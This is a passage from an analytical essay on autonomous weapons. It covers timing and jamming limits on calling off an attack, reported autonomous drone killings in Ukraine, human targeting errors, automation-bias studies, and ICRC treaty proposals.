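6. **There is enough time.** When USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets in 2024, commanders elsewhere saw what was happening too late to send the code word for friendly fire.

Because all six are necessary, the chance of stopping an attack is lower than the chance that any one of them holds. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold together in

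$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

of attacks. Buying a perfect camera raises this to only 59%, since the other five conditions are no better than before. If the link never works, the figure is zero whatever the army spends on cameras and training. (The 90% is invented, and in practice the conditions are not independent, because a tired crew both notices less and decides more slowly.)

### Ways of stopping a weapon

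A loitering munition is the easiest of these weapons to call off, because it spends most of its flight circling. Until it dives, the operator can keep it circling. Some designs also let the operator abort the dive, after which the munition climbs and can attack again later. It still carries explosives, and its fuel or battery will run out, so unless it can land safely, the operator has to crash it somewhere empty or detonate it in the air.

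A missile that homes on a laser spot can also change course. Someone on the launching aircraft or on the ground points the laser at the target, and the missile steers towards the reflection. If that person moves the spot, the missile follows it. Quéguiner recounts a case that NATO described at a press briefing on 18 April 1999. A pilot attacking an enemy radar noticed a church close by after he had launched, so he steered the weapon away from the target and let it explode in some woods. NATO had a strong motive to publicise this story four days after the attack on the convoy, but it shows that a pilot can meet all six conditions with a weapon already in the air.

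An army can also set limits before launch, so that the weapon returns, destroys itself or disarms when a timer runs out or it reaches the edge of a permitted area. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that would impose such limits on duration and area. Their main advantage is that they work without a communications link, but they don't respond to events during the attack. A one-hour limit protects someone who surrenders after the hour is up, but the weapon could still attack someone who surrenders after 50 minutes.

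Gunners have none of these options once a howitzer shell leaves the barrel. It may be in the air for half a minute or longer, and they can't bring it back. This alone doesn't make artillery unlawful, and a drone that nobody can recall is not automatically worse than a shell. But the gunners have at least chosen the point of impact, and an observer may have looked at it moments before they fired.

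### Thirty seconds in the air

Suppose a missile flies for 30 seconds and can no longer be diverted to empty ground in the last 5. Sending the picture to the operator and the command back to the missile takes another 2 seconds in total. That leaves the operator 23 seconds to notice a change, decide what to do and act. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The 5 seconds depend on where the empty ground is. A weapon that can accelerate sideways at $a$ metres per second squared needs

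$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}}$$

seconds to move $d$ metres off its path. With $a = 10$, roughly the strength of gravity, it takes 5 seconds to reach a field 125 metres to one side. In a town where the nearest open space is 500 metres away it takes 10 seconds, and the operator's 23 seconds shrink to 18.

He also has the full 23 seconds only if the change happens at launch. If the child comes out of her doorway ten seconds into the flight, he has 13. In general, an operator who needs $h$ seconds to respond can do so in time only if the change happens within the first $T - 7 - h$ seconds of a flight lasting $T$ seconds. An operator who takes 4 seconds to notice, 3 to decide and 1 to act can respond to changes in the first 15 seconds of a 30-second flight.

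The table gives the share of changes that come early enough, assuming a change is equally likely at every moment of the flight. The last column is for software on the weapon, which has no link delay and is assumed to react in half a second.

| Flight time | Operator (8 seconds to react) | Software on board |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | none | 45% |
| 21 seconds, as in Kabul | 29% | 74% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 82% |
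| 60 seconds | 75% | 91% |

Even with a good link and an alert operator, half the changes in a 30-second flight come too late for him to act on. He is also least likely to have anticipated these changes, because someone who enters the danger area near the end of the flight may have been well outside it at launch, as in the earlier calculation about the running child.

Getting permission also takes time. If the operator has to ask an officer, who needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and reply, the total is 28 seconds and the operator can never stop this missile. A bomber crew that sees a red cross can circle while it waits for an answer, but a missile can't. A force that wants its operators to divert missiles therefore has to give them permission beforehand.

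Longer flights give an operator plenty of time to react. Some Tomahawk cruise missiles can take about 100 minutes to reach a distant target. The operator can use that time only if the missile was built to accept a new command and somebody keeps a camera on the target throughout the flight.

A small attack drone is slower than a missile and can turn away much later. If the drone diving at the soldier in the trench can still turn away one second before impact, and its radio link adds a 0.3-second delay, its pilot has 2.7 of the 4 seconds to understand what the raised hands mean. A pilot who is already looking through the camera and has been told to expect surrenders might manage it, but one supervising six drones almost certainly won't.

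### Why jamming pushes armies towards weapons that finish alone

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so that the drone's receiver can't pick out the commands. Distance favours the defender. In open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if the operator is $d_o$ from the drone and a jammer of equal power is $d_j$ from it, the noise is stronger than the command by a factor of

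$$\left(\frac{d_o}{d_j}\right)^2$$

The factor is 400 when the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 500 metres from the jammer, and it rises to 10,000 when the drone has closed to 100 metres from the jammer. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the operator, but a jammer beside the target is most effective in the last seconds of an attack, when a command to stop would matter most. The operator may still receive video for a while, because his own receiver is far from the jammer, so he could see the child but be unable to stop the attack.

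Armies have responded by moving functions onto the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision has so far been used on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, when the drone locks onto a target an operator has already chosen. Some drones can also navigate by themselves. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians, Marking Ominous Shift* reports that a Russian model called the V2U compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukraine is so good at jamming satellite navigation.

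Outlook India points out that resisting jamming doesn't by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon. But once a drone can finish an attack without a link to its operator, its makers have less reason to preserve that link, and the operator who chose the target may be unable to change or cancel the attack.

Drones can withstand jamming without autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands and is unaffected by radio noise. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but while it is intact the pilot can turn the drone away at the last moment.

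A designer could also build a drone that attacks only while it is receiving a signal to continue and breaks off if the link fails. That would be the safest rule for civilians, but an enemy could defeat every such drone by jamming the link. An army under heavy jamming is unlikely to adopt this rule for the weapons it relies on most.

### The test near Bakhmut

The claim that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine was reported on 10 June 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire. New Scientist had heard it from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, at a Ukrainian embassy press event. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom relays the details in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*.

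About two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front in about ten minutes. They switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched the area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators received no video and could not intervene. Afterwards, piloted drones flown over the area showed several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

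The physical evidence comes entirely from those later flights. There is no recording of the attacks, so someone had to infer from the bodies and the lorry that the ten drones were responsible. That is plausible, but this was an active front, where artillery or ordinary drones could have killed the same men. Footage of the area from just before the test would make the inference much stronger, but neither Glavcom nor RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* mentions any. Accounts also differ slightly on the number of deaths, with Glavcom reporting "several" and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reporting at least two.

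All the claims about how the drones behaved come from Kokhanovskyy. He makes drones, and he told New Scientist that the government was discussing looser limits on autonomy with defence companies, so he has an interest in persuading people that the technology works. On the other hand, RBC-Ukraine reports that Aero Center had no connection with the test, and Kokhanovskyy claimed less than a salesman might, describing it as a one-off experiment that did not lead to wider use.

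If his account is accurate, the test lacked nearly everything needed to revise an attack after launch. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area the drones had to search. Limiting the search to that area would have protected people outside it. Nobody could have found out, then or later, whether a soldier inside it raised his hands, because the drones kept no record of what they saw.

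The Ukrainian defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, according to Glavcom. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone unit had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. RBC-Ukraine reports that such tests also remain the exception for practical reasons, because they are very complicated to plan and risk hitting friendly troops or civilian objects. But the policy may be shifting. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests have been reported.

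### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that artificial intelligence alone had guided the drone. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage.

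In their account, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and then choose its own aim point, probably the propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. The drone never reached the station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to get round a nearby building. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and exploded, scattering fragments around the area.

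The best physical evidence comes from other drones of the same kind. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two that had not fully exploded. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer costing a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the parts were its product. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Accounts differ on whether that drone's computer survived. Meduza describes officials discussing the unencrypted module "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", while The Insider says the computers were in the wreckage of other drones.

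The Ukrainian side's experts also make claims that outsiders can't check without the files. They say the module held terrain images and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack, and that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

The conclusion that this drone chose its own target is an inference. The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering it. They are weaker evidence that it was selecting a target, because a drone that flies to a stored location and crashes there doesn't need an antenna either, and could use the same computer and terrain images to find its way. The code would distinguish these two possibilities, but so far only the Ukrainian side has described it. Russia hasn't publicly confirmed any of this account. The case is still better documented than Bakhmut, because reporters photographed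 the hardware and its manufacturer identified it.

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons should both be careful about what they conclude from the deaths, which seem to have resulted from the drone's failure to avoid a wall. Piloted drones hit walls too. A pilot with a live picture might have seen the building, or the people near it, and turned away, but only if he had wanted to. His commanders had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and if they were content to kill the people buying fuel there, a working link would not have saved anyone.

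Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is out of contact, only what its operators did before launch can count in deciding who is responsible. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators had selected a place and a category of object, not the people who were killed. Because the drone had no antenna, any instruction to stop also had to be in its software before take-off.

### What a machine could revise by itself

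Software has an advantage in the final seconds. In a ten-second flight, the operator in the table has no time to stop the attack, while onboard software has time to respond to nearly half of the changes. If a soldier raises his hands four seconds before impact, software may be the only thing quick enough to respond, unless a pilot is looking straight at him.

A weapon can respond only to changes that someone built it to detect. A designer could program it to turn away if more people are near the target than at launch, if a friendly transmitter answers, or if the picture no longer resembles the target. Its camera couldn't show that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago, or that the six figures at the tree line are a lost patrol. Somebody would have to send it that information over a communications link. The Zaporizhzhia drone had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but nothing in the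 accounts of it suggests that its makers designed it to turn away from people.

Speed and detection can be put together. Suppose that in the 30-second flight the operator recognises 80% of the changes he has time for, and the software only 40%. The operator then stops $0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$ of the attacks that ought to stop, and the software stops $0.82 \times 0.4 = 33\%$. Now suppose the weapon turns away whenever either of them objects, and their mistakes in recognition are independent. In the first half of the flight, when both have time, they catch $1 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 88\%$ of the changes. In the next 32% of the flight only the software has time, and it catches 40%. Together they stop

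$$0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.32 \times 0.4 \approx 57\%$$

The software and the operator together achieve a much better result than either does alone, which is an argument for giving a weapon its own ability to abort even when a person is watching. But it is optimistic to assume that their errors are independent, because smoke that hides a child from the software usually hides her from the operator as well. Letting either one abort will also break off more lawful attacks.

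Diverting a weapon also means choosing where else it will land. The pilot over Yugoslavia noticed a church, but he also saw some woods and judged that he could safely put the weapon there. Software would have to make that judgement too, or steer towards a place that someone had marked as empty before launch, though in a town under attack people may since have gone there to hide.

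## How well people judge in the same situations

An operator with a clear picture, a working link and enough time must still notice the raised hands or the child, and act on what he sees. The case for keeping a person able to intervene depends on operators usually doing both. People have sometimes done so in very difficult circumstances, but others with good information have fired anyway.

### What a person can add

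People can recognise one another from very few visual cues. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) describes units so close-knit that soldiers instantly recognise each other's silhouette and gait in the dark. A gunner who had served with the lost patrol might have recognised its members by their walk before the radio message came. Software can also recognise a person's gait, but only if someone has recorded it first.

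A person who is unsure can also check by radioing the next unit, asking the soldier beside him or shouting to the people he sees. Nobody has to design these checks in advance.

People sometimes doubt what they are told, even when their instructions are clear. *Army of None* opens with the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. He correctly reported a malfunction. But three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

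A person can also choose restraint where the law would let him shoot, as Scharre's sniper team did with the girl and her goats.

These examples show that people can judge these situations well, but not how often they do, because armies seldom record the times someone had the same chance and missed it.

### A firefight where every report agreed

In August 2009 Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. His men were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and hurt two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

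Three reports that agree are strong evidence only if they can go wrong separately. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently, all three will be wrong together once in a thousand times. But the snipers and the machine-gun team may have been looking at the same movement, and everyone was expecting the enemy. In that case one mistake could make all the reports wrong, and the chance of error would be much closer to one in ten. (The 10% is invented.)

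Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But the reports that reached him didn't contradict each other, so the system would have needed information he didn't have, such as the exact positions of the other two platoons on the ridge.

He still wants a human to make the decision, though he accepts AI that informs it. His main argument is that ground combat requires people to infer intentions from context, and that software only compares its input with patterns it has learned. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

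Ramos's story gives this argument little support, since he had elite soldiers, air support and radio, and still got it wrong. It better supports another reason to keep a person in charge, which is that a person can take responsibility. Ramos told his commander straight away that the decision and the responsibility were his. Someone could value that and still think a machine would hit the wrong people less often.

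### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there, and attributed it to the airliner. They radioed warnings and got no answer. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board.

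The airliner had been climbing the whole time, and the ship's own computers had recorded the climb. Navy investigators concluded that stress and expectation had probably led some of the crew to distort what they saw without realising it. They called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expect an attack interpret new information to fit that expectation. The crew of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not in a gun battle, tracked the same aircraft, and their captain judged that it was not a threat.

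The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft's climb and civilian code, but the crew had to work out what these meant. The large screens didn't show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and notice which way it was changing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore put it too strongly in *What is Human in Judgment?* when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this.

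The Patriot crew in 2003 believed an incorrect display, whereas the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effect. They needed to know when the machine was likely to be wrong, which is hard for a tired crew to work out under fire.

### Shooting under threat

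Experiments support the idea that fear makes people misread others. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who either had a gun and fired or had no gun and surrendered. When a small cannon could fire plastic bullets at the officers, they shot surrendering suspects more often. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that frightened officers acted more on the threat they expected than on what was in front of them.

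Merely holding a weapon may also affect judgement. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller describe an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns. They also review research on how noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure affect soldiers. A tank gunner identifies targets less accurately when he has to listen to his commander while operating the gun, because he is dividing his attention.

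They connect this research to a real case in Afghanistan, where American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass with sickles in an area where other Americans had come under attack. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the women for men, because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one person and injured four others aged between six and seventeen.

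Trabucco and Heller also cite a finding that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. The figure must refer to casualties caused by American and allied forces, since United Nations counts attributed most of the others to the Taliban and other insurgents. It also leaves out the times when soldiers identified people correctly, so it isn't an error rate.

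### Taking advice from a machine

An operator supervising a targeting system has to judge the machine as well as the scene. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people do this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

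People with a little background in AI changed their answers most often after advice from the AI. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed an answer.

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system they believe is well tested.

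Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025, and compared the results with those of 702 students and graduates of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the comparison group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

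The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when Kahn and colleagues described it as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

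The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem for human-machine teams. But the figure for cadets is based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). It may therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

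People were much easier to sway in a simulation described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided again before choosing whether to launch a missile.

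When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, it would have fallen to

$$0.721 \times 0.417 + 0.279 \times 0.583 \approx 46\%$$

so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. They were also less likely to give way if they had first identified civilians than if they had identified enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues attribute to reluctance to kill.

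The difference between the two tasks probably matters more than the difference between the participants. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the advice against a guide to the wing and tail shapes, but in the drone simulation the symbols had gone and they had only their memory and the robot's opinion. An operator who receives a label but can't look at the evidence again is in the same position as the people in the drone simulation. The researchers didn't design the simulation to resemble real military procedures, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would give way.

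People can still defer to an adviser after months of working together. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 48% of the cadets changed their answers. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, nearly all of those cadets changed their answers again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked to reconsider. The result still raises doubts about relying on an operator's restraint when his software recommends the opposite.

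In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked alone. An operator who trains for months with a targeting aid may therefore be bad at catching its mistakes, because he has learned to make the same ones.

Some newer military research is more encouraging about workload. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory simulation in which 13 soldiers operated a mixed force of crewed and robotic vehicles for two weeks. Their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. But the study measured workload and coordination, and an operator who has stopped checking may also report a manageable workload.

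### Ronald Arkin's case for robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks soldiers' "dismal record" of obeying the law leaves room for machines to do better. He argues that if machines did better, using them could save civilians and would be morally required. Trabucco and Heller set out six reasons he gives.

**A robot doesn't need to survive.** Arkin argues that a soldier who thinks someone is about to shoot him may fire first, while a robot can wait and risk destruction. The police experiment supports what he says about people. A remotely controlled robot has the same advantage and keeps a person in charge, but its operator isn't always safe. In Ukraine the enemy hunts drone operators, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of them in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Physical safety also doesn't prevent every error, since nobody was shooting at the team that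 ran the mistaken Kabul strike. Testing Arkin's claim would require comparing wrongful shootings by soldiers on the spot, remote operators and autonomous weapons in similar situations, and there appears to be no such comparison.

**A robot feels no anger, hatred or exhaustion.** Pfaff, in *Ethics Of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, accepts that anger, revenge and frustration give rise to war crimes. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects that systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. A robot that feels no hatred will still carry out a hateful order, and it won't feel pity either. The drone crew near Bakhmut in 2023 had decided to kill a Russian soldier but changed their minds when he pleaded. To tell which effect is larger, we would need to know how many unlawful killings soldiers commit in the heat of the moment, how many they commit under orders, and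 how often mercy stops them. Courts and historians have studied many individual cases, but nobody seems to have such counts.

A robot can have better sensors, but a person with a screen can use them too. At Kabul the child was already visible on the feed, but the operators did not notice. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that identifies the weapons people carry through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. That is impressive, but it is weak evidence of what a drone could identify from above through smoke. The relevant test would compare a person and a machine using the same sensor feed.

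**Arkin argues that a robot doesn't fit the facts to an expected attack.** He has the error on the Vincennes in mind. Trabucco and Heller similarly argue that a machine won't classify an unknown vehicle as an enemy merely because enemies are expected. But designers can build expectations into software, as they did with Patriot's overly broad criteria. A good experiment would give people and machines the same misleading warning before an ambiguous scene and measure how much it changes their answers. No public test of a weapon seems to have done this.

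**A robot can combine more information, faster.** Many computer systems can do this, and one with the right positions would have helped Ramos. But adding sources doesn't help if they share a mistake, as the targeting records for the school in Minab may have. Evidence for this advantage would have to show fewer wrong targets, not just more targets per hour.

**A robot can report soldiers who break the law.** A camera that nobody can switch off would be useful, whether or not it is attached to a weapon. But the army that owns the robot decides what it records and who sees the recording. The drones in the test near Bakhmut kept no record of what they attacked. Evidence for this claim would be cases where an army's own robots led to investigations that would not otherwise have happened.

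Good evidence supports much of what Arkin says about people, but very little supports his claims about machines. His argument is also conditional, as is Deptula's in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Deptula expects benefits if engineers design the weapons responsibly and armies apply suitable controls. Soldiers' faults and the promise of careful design do not show that a particular weapon does better than a person would.

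Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines did comply with the law better than people, banning them would mean preferring more deaths to fewer. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that giving a machine a role that depended on human judgement changes the character of war, and that this change needs scrutiny in itself. A better accident record would answer the worry about deaths but not the one about the character of war.

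### Judging and only approving

The comparison so far is between a machine and a person who actually makes the decision, but an operator can press a button for every strike without deciding much.

To judge a strike, a person needs evidence besides the machine's recommendation, time to consider it and a real option to refuse. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) reports that West Point cadets who helped to develop training software for commanders of autonomous weapons divided the ability to judge into understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. Understanding includes knowing what the weapon can and can't do. A person who only approves the machine's recommendation may lack all of these, but the record of the strike will look the same.

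Time pressure can lead operators to approve targets instead of judging them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that such pressure can make human oversight more formal than meaningful, and The Cipher Brief makes the same point about Ukraine, where there may be more targets than any operator can review.

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza, is largely about this difference. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and one described his own role as a "stamp of approval". The sources also said that the army knew the system was wrong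 in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important judgement may have been a commander's choice of that level, long before anyone looked at a particular name. That commander would then bear much of the responsibility for the errors it let through.

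At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, it would take about 185 officers the same five weeks. The difference shows roughly how much checking an army can avoid by accepting the software's answer, though not every name on the list necessarily led to a strike.

Twenty seconds might be enough if other analysts had already studied the file for hours and the officer was confirming that nothing had changed. But if he checked only whether the target was a man, every man the software had wrongly marked would pass.

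Approval rates alone can't show whether a reviewer is checking a system's suggestions or just approving them. If the system is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of its suggestions, but so will a careless one who occasionally presses the wrong button. An army could test reviewers by mixing false targets into a training exercise, with evidence that they are false which a careful reviewer could find, and counting how many each reviewer rejects.

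### A fair comparison

When Trabucco and Heller wrote, nobody had systematically compared how well soldiers and autonomous weapons comply with the law, and there still seems to be no public test that does. They propose breaking each decision into parts and assessing how well people and machines perform each part, now and in future. To spare a civilian lorry full of building supplies, for instance, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry and that it is civilian, and must identify its cargo. Small chances of error in each part add up, as they do with the six conditions for stopping an attack.

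Testing parts of the decision separately would help explain the errors, but the whole decision needs testing too. The person and the machine should face the same scenes, with the same information and the same time to decide. The scenes should include raised hands in smoke, lost friendly patrols, children entering the street and enemies pretending to surrender. Many should contain no reason to hold fire, or a system could get a perfect score by never attacking.

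Giving a person and a machine the same information is harder than it sounds. If the machine receives radio signals that the person can't see, a better score may reflect better data rather than better judgement. But if the person isn't allowed to use a radio, they lose one of their main advantages. Researchers would therefore need one test with identical information, to compare judgement, and another in which each has everything it would have in the field, to help an army choose between them.

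People and machines working together need a test of their own, because their separate scores don't determine the result. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 planned attacks ought to stop. A person alone stops 80 of them and a machine alone stops 70, and each also wrongly stops 5% of the 900 lawful attacks. (All these figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | Stopped out of 100 that should stop | Lawful attacks stopped out of 900 |
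|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 45 |
| Machine alone | 70 | 45 |
| Person who always accepts the machine's answer | 70 | 45 |
| Either can stop the attack, independent errors | 94 | 88 |
| Both must agree to stop it, independent errors | 56 | 2 |

A person who accepts whatever the machine recommends makes ten fewer correct decisions than he would alone. Letting either of them stop an attack raises the number of correct decisions to 94. As with the missile in flight, this gain shrinks if the same smoke prevents both from seeing clearly.

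*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes another way of combining a person's judgement with a machine's, which can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose an operator with a clear view is 90% sure that a man is surrendering, while software that wasn't trained to recognise the gesture puts the chance at 10%. Averaging the two gives 50%, but the operator should have kept his own estimate.

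Asking the person to answer before he sees the machine's recommendation isn't enough to keep it from swaying him. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulation answered first, but when the robot then gave a different answer, they changed their minds most of the time. The test should record both answers so that researchers can see whether the recommendation corrected a mistake or caused one.

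The test would also have to be large. A machine that makes no mistakes in 60 surrender scenes could still have a true error rate of about 5%, since at that rate it has roughly a one in twenty chance of judging all 60 correctly. The people taking part should be tired and under pressure, as they would be in the field, and the scenes should come from places that the machine's designers haven't seen. After the first round, a team playing the enemy should study the mistakes made by both the people and the machine and try to cause more of them.

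## What rules have been proposed

States have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without results from any test like the one just described, so they have had to guess how well people and machines will recognise a surrender, friendly forces or an arriving civilian. The main proposals differ over who should be in a position to notice these things, and when.

### The Red Cross proposal

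The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and limits the rest. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose operators can't adequately anticipate their effects. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, stressed in August 2026 that the organisation isn't asking states to prohibit all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

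In 2019 the ICRC's director-general, Yves Daccord, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and asked only that a person be able to intervene at any time during an operation, Reuters reported in *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars*. By 2021 the ICRC was recommending that states prohibit some types. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, its president at the time, Maurer, asked how injured soldiers would be spared "when there is no one there to recognize they are hors de combat".

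The strongest practical argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that nobody would then have to build a system that recognises soldiers or detects surrender, or decide how many surrenders it may miss. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawfully attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons.

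There is also an ethical argument for the ban, which would apply however accurate the weapons were, even if they recognised every surrender. Gisel told AFP that weapons aimed at people reduce human beings to data and let a machine process decide who lives and who dies (Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026)). The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president made the same point in a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, calling the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

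The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons that attack objects to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would rule out a requisitioned bus, which may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reports that an earlier joint appeal by the two organisations asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The appeal also called for limits on where, when and for how long an army uses these weapons, and on the scale of force.

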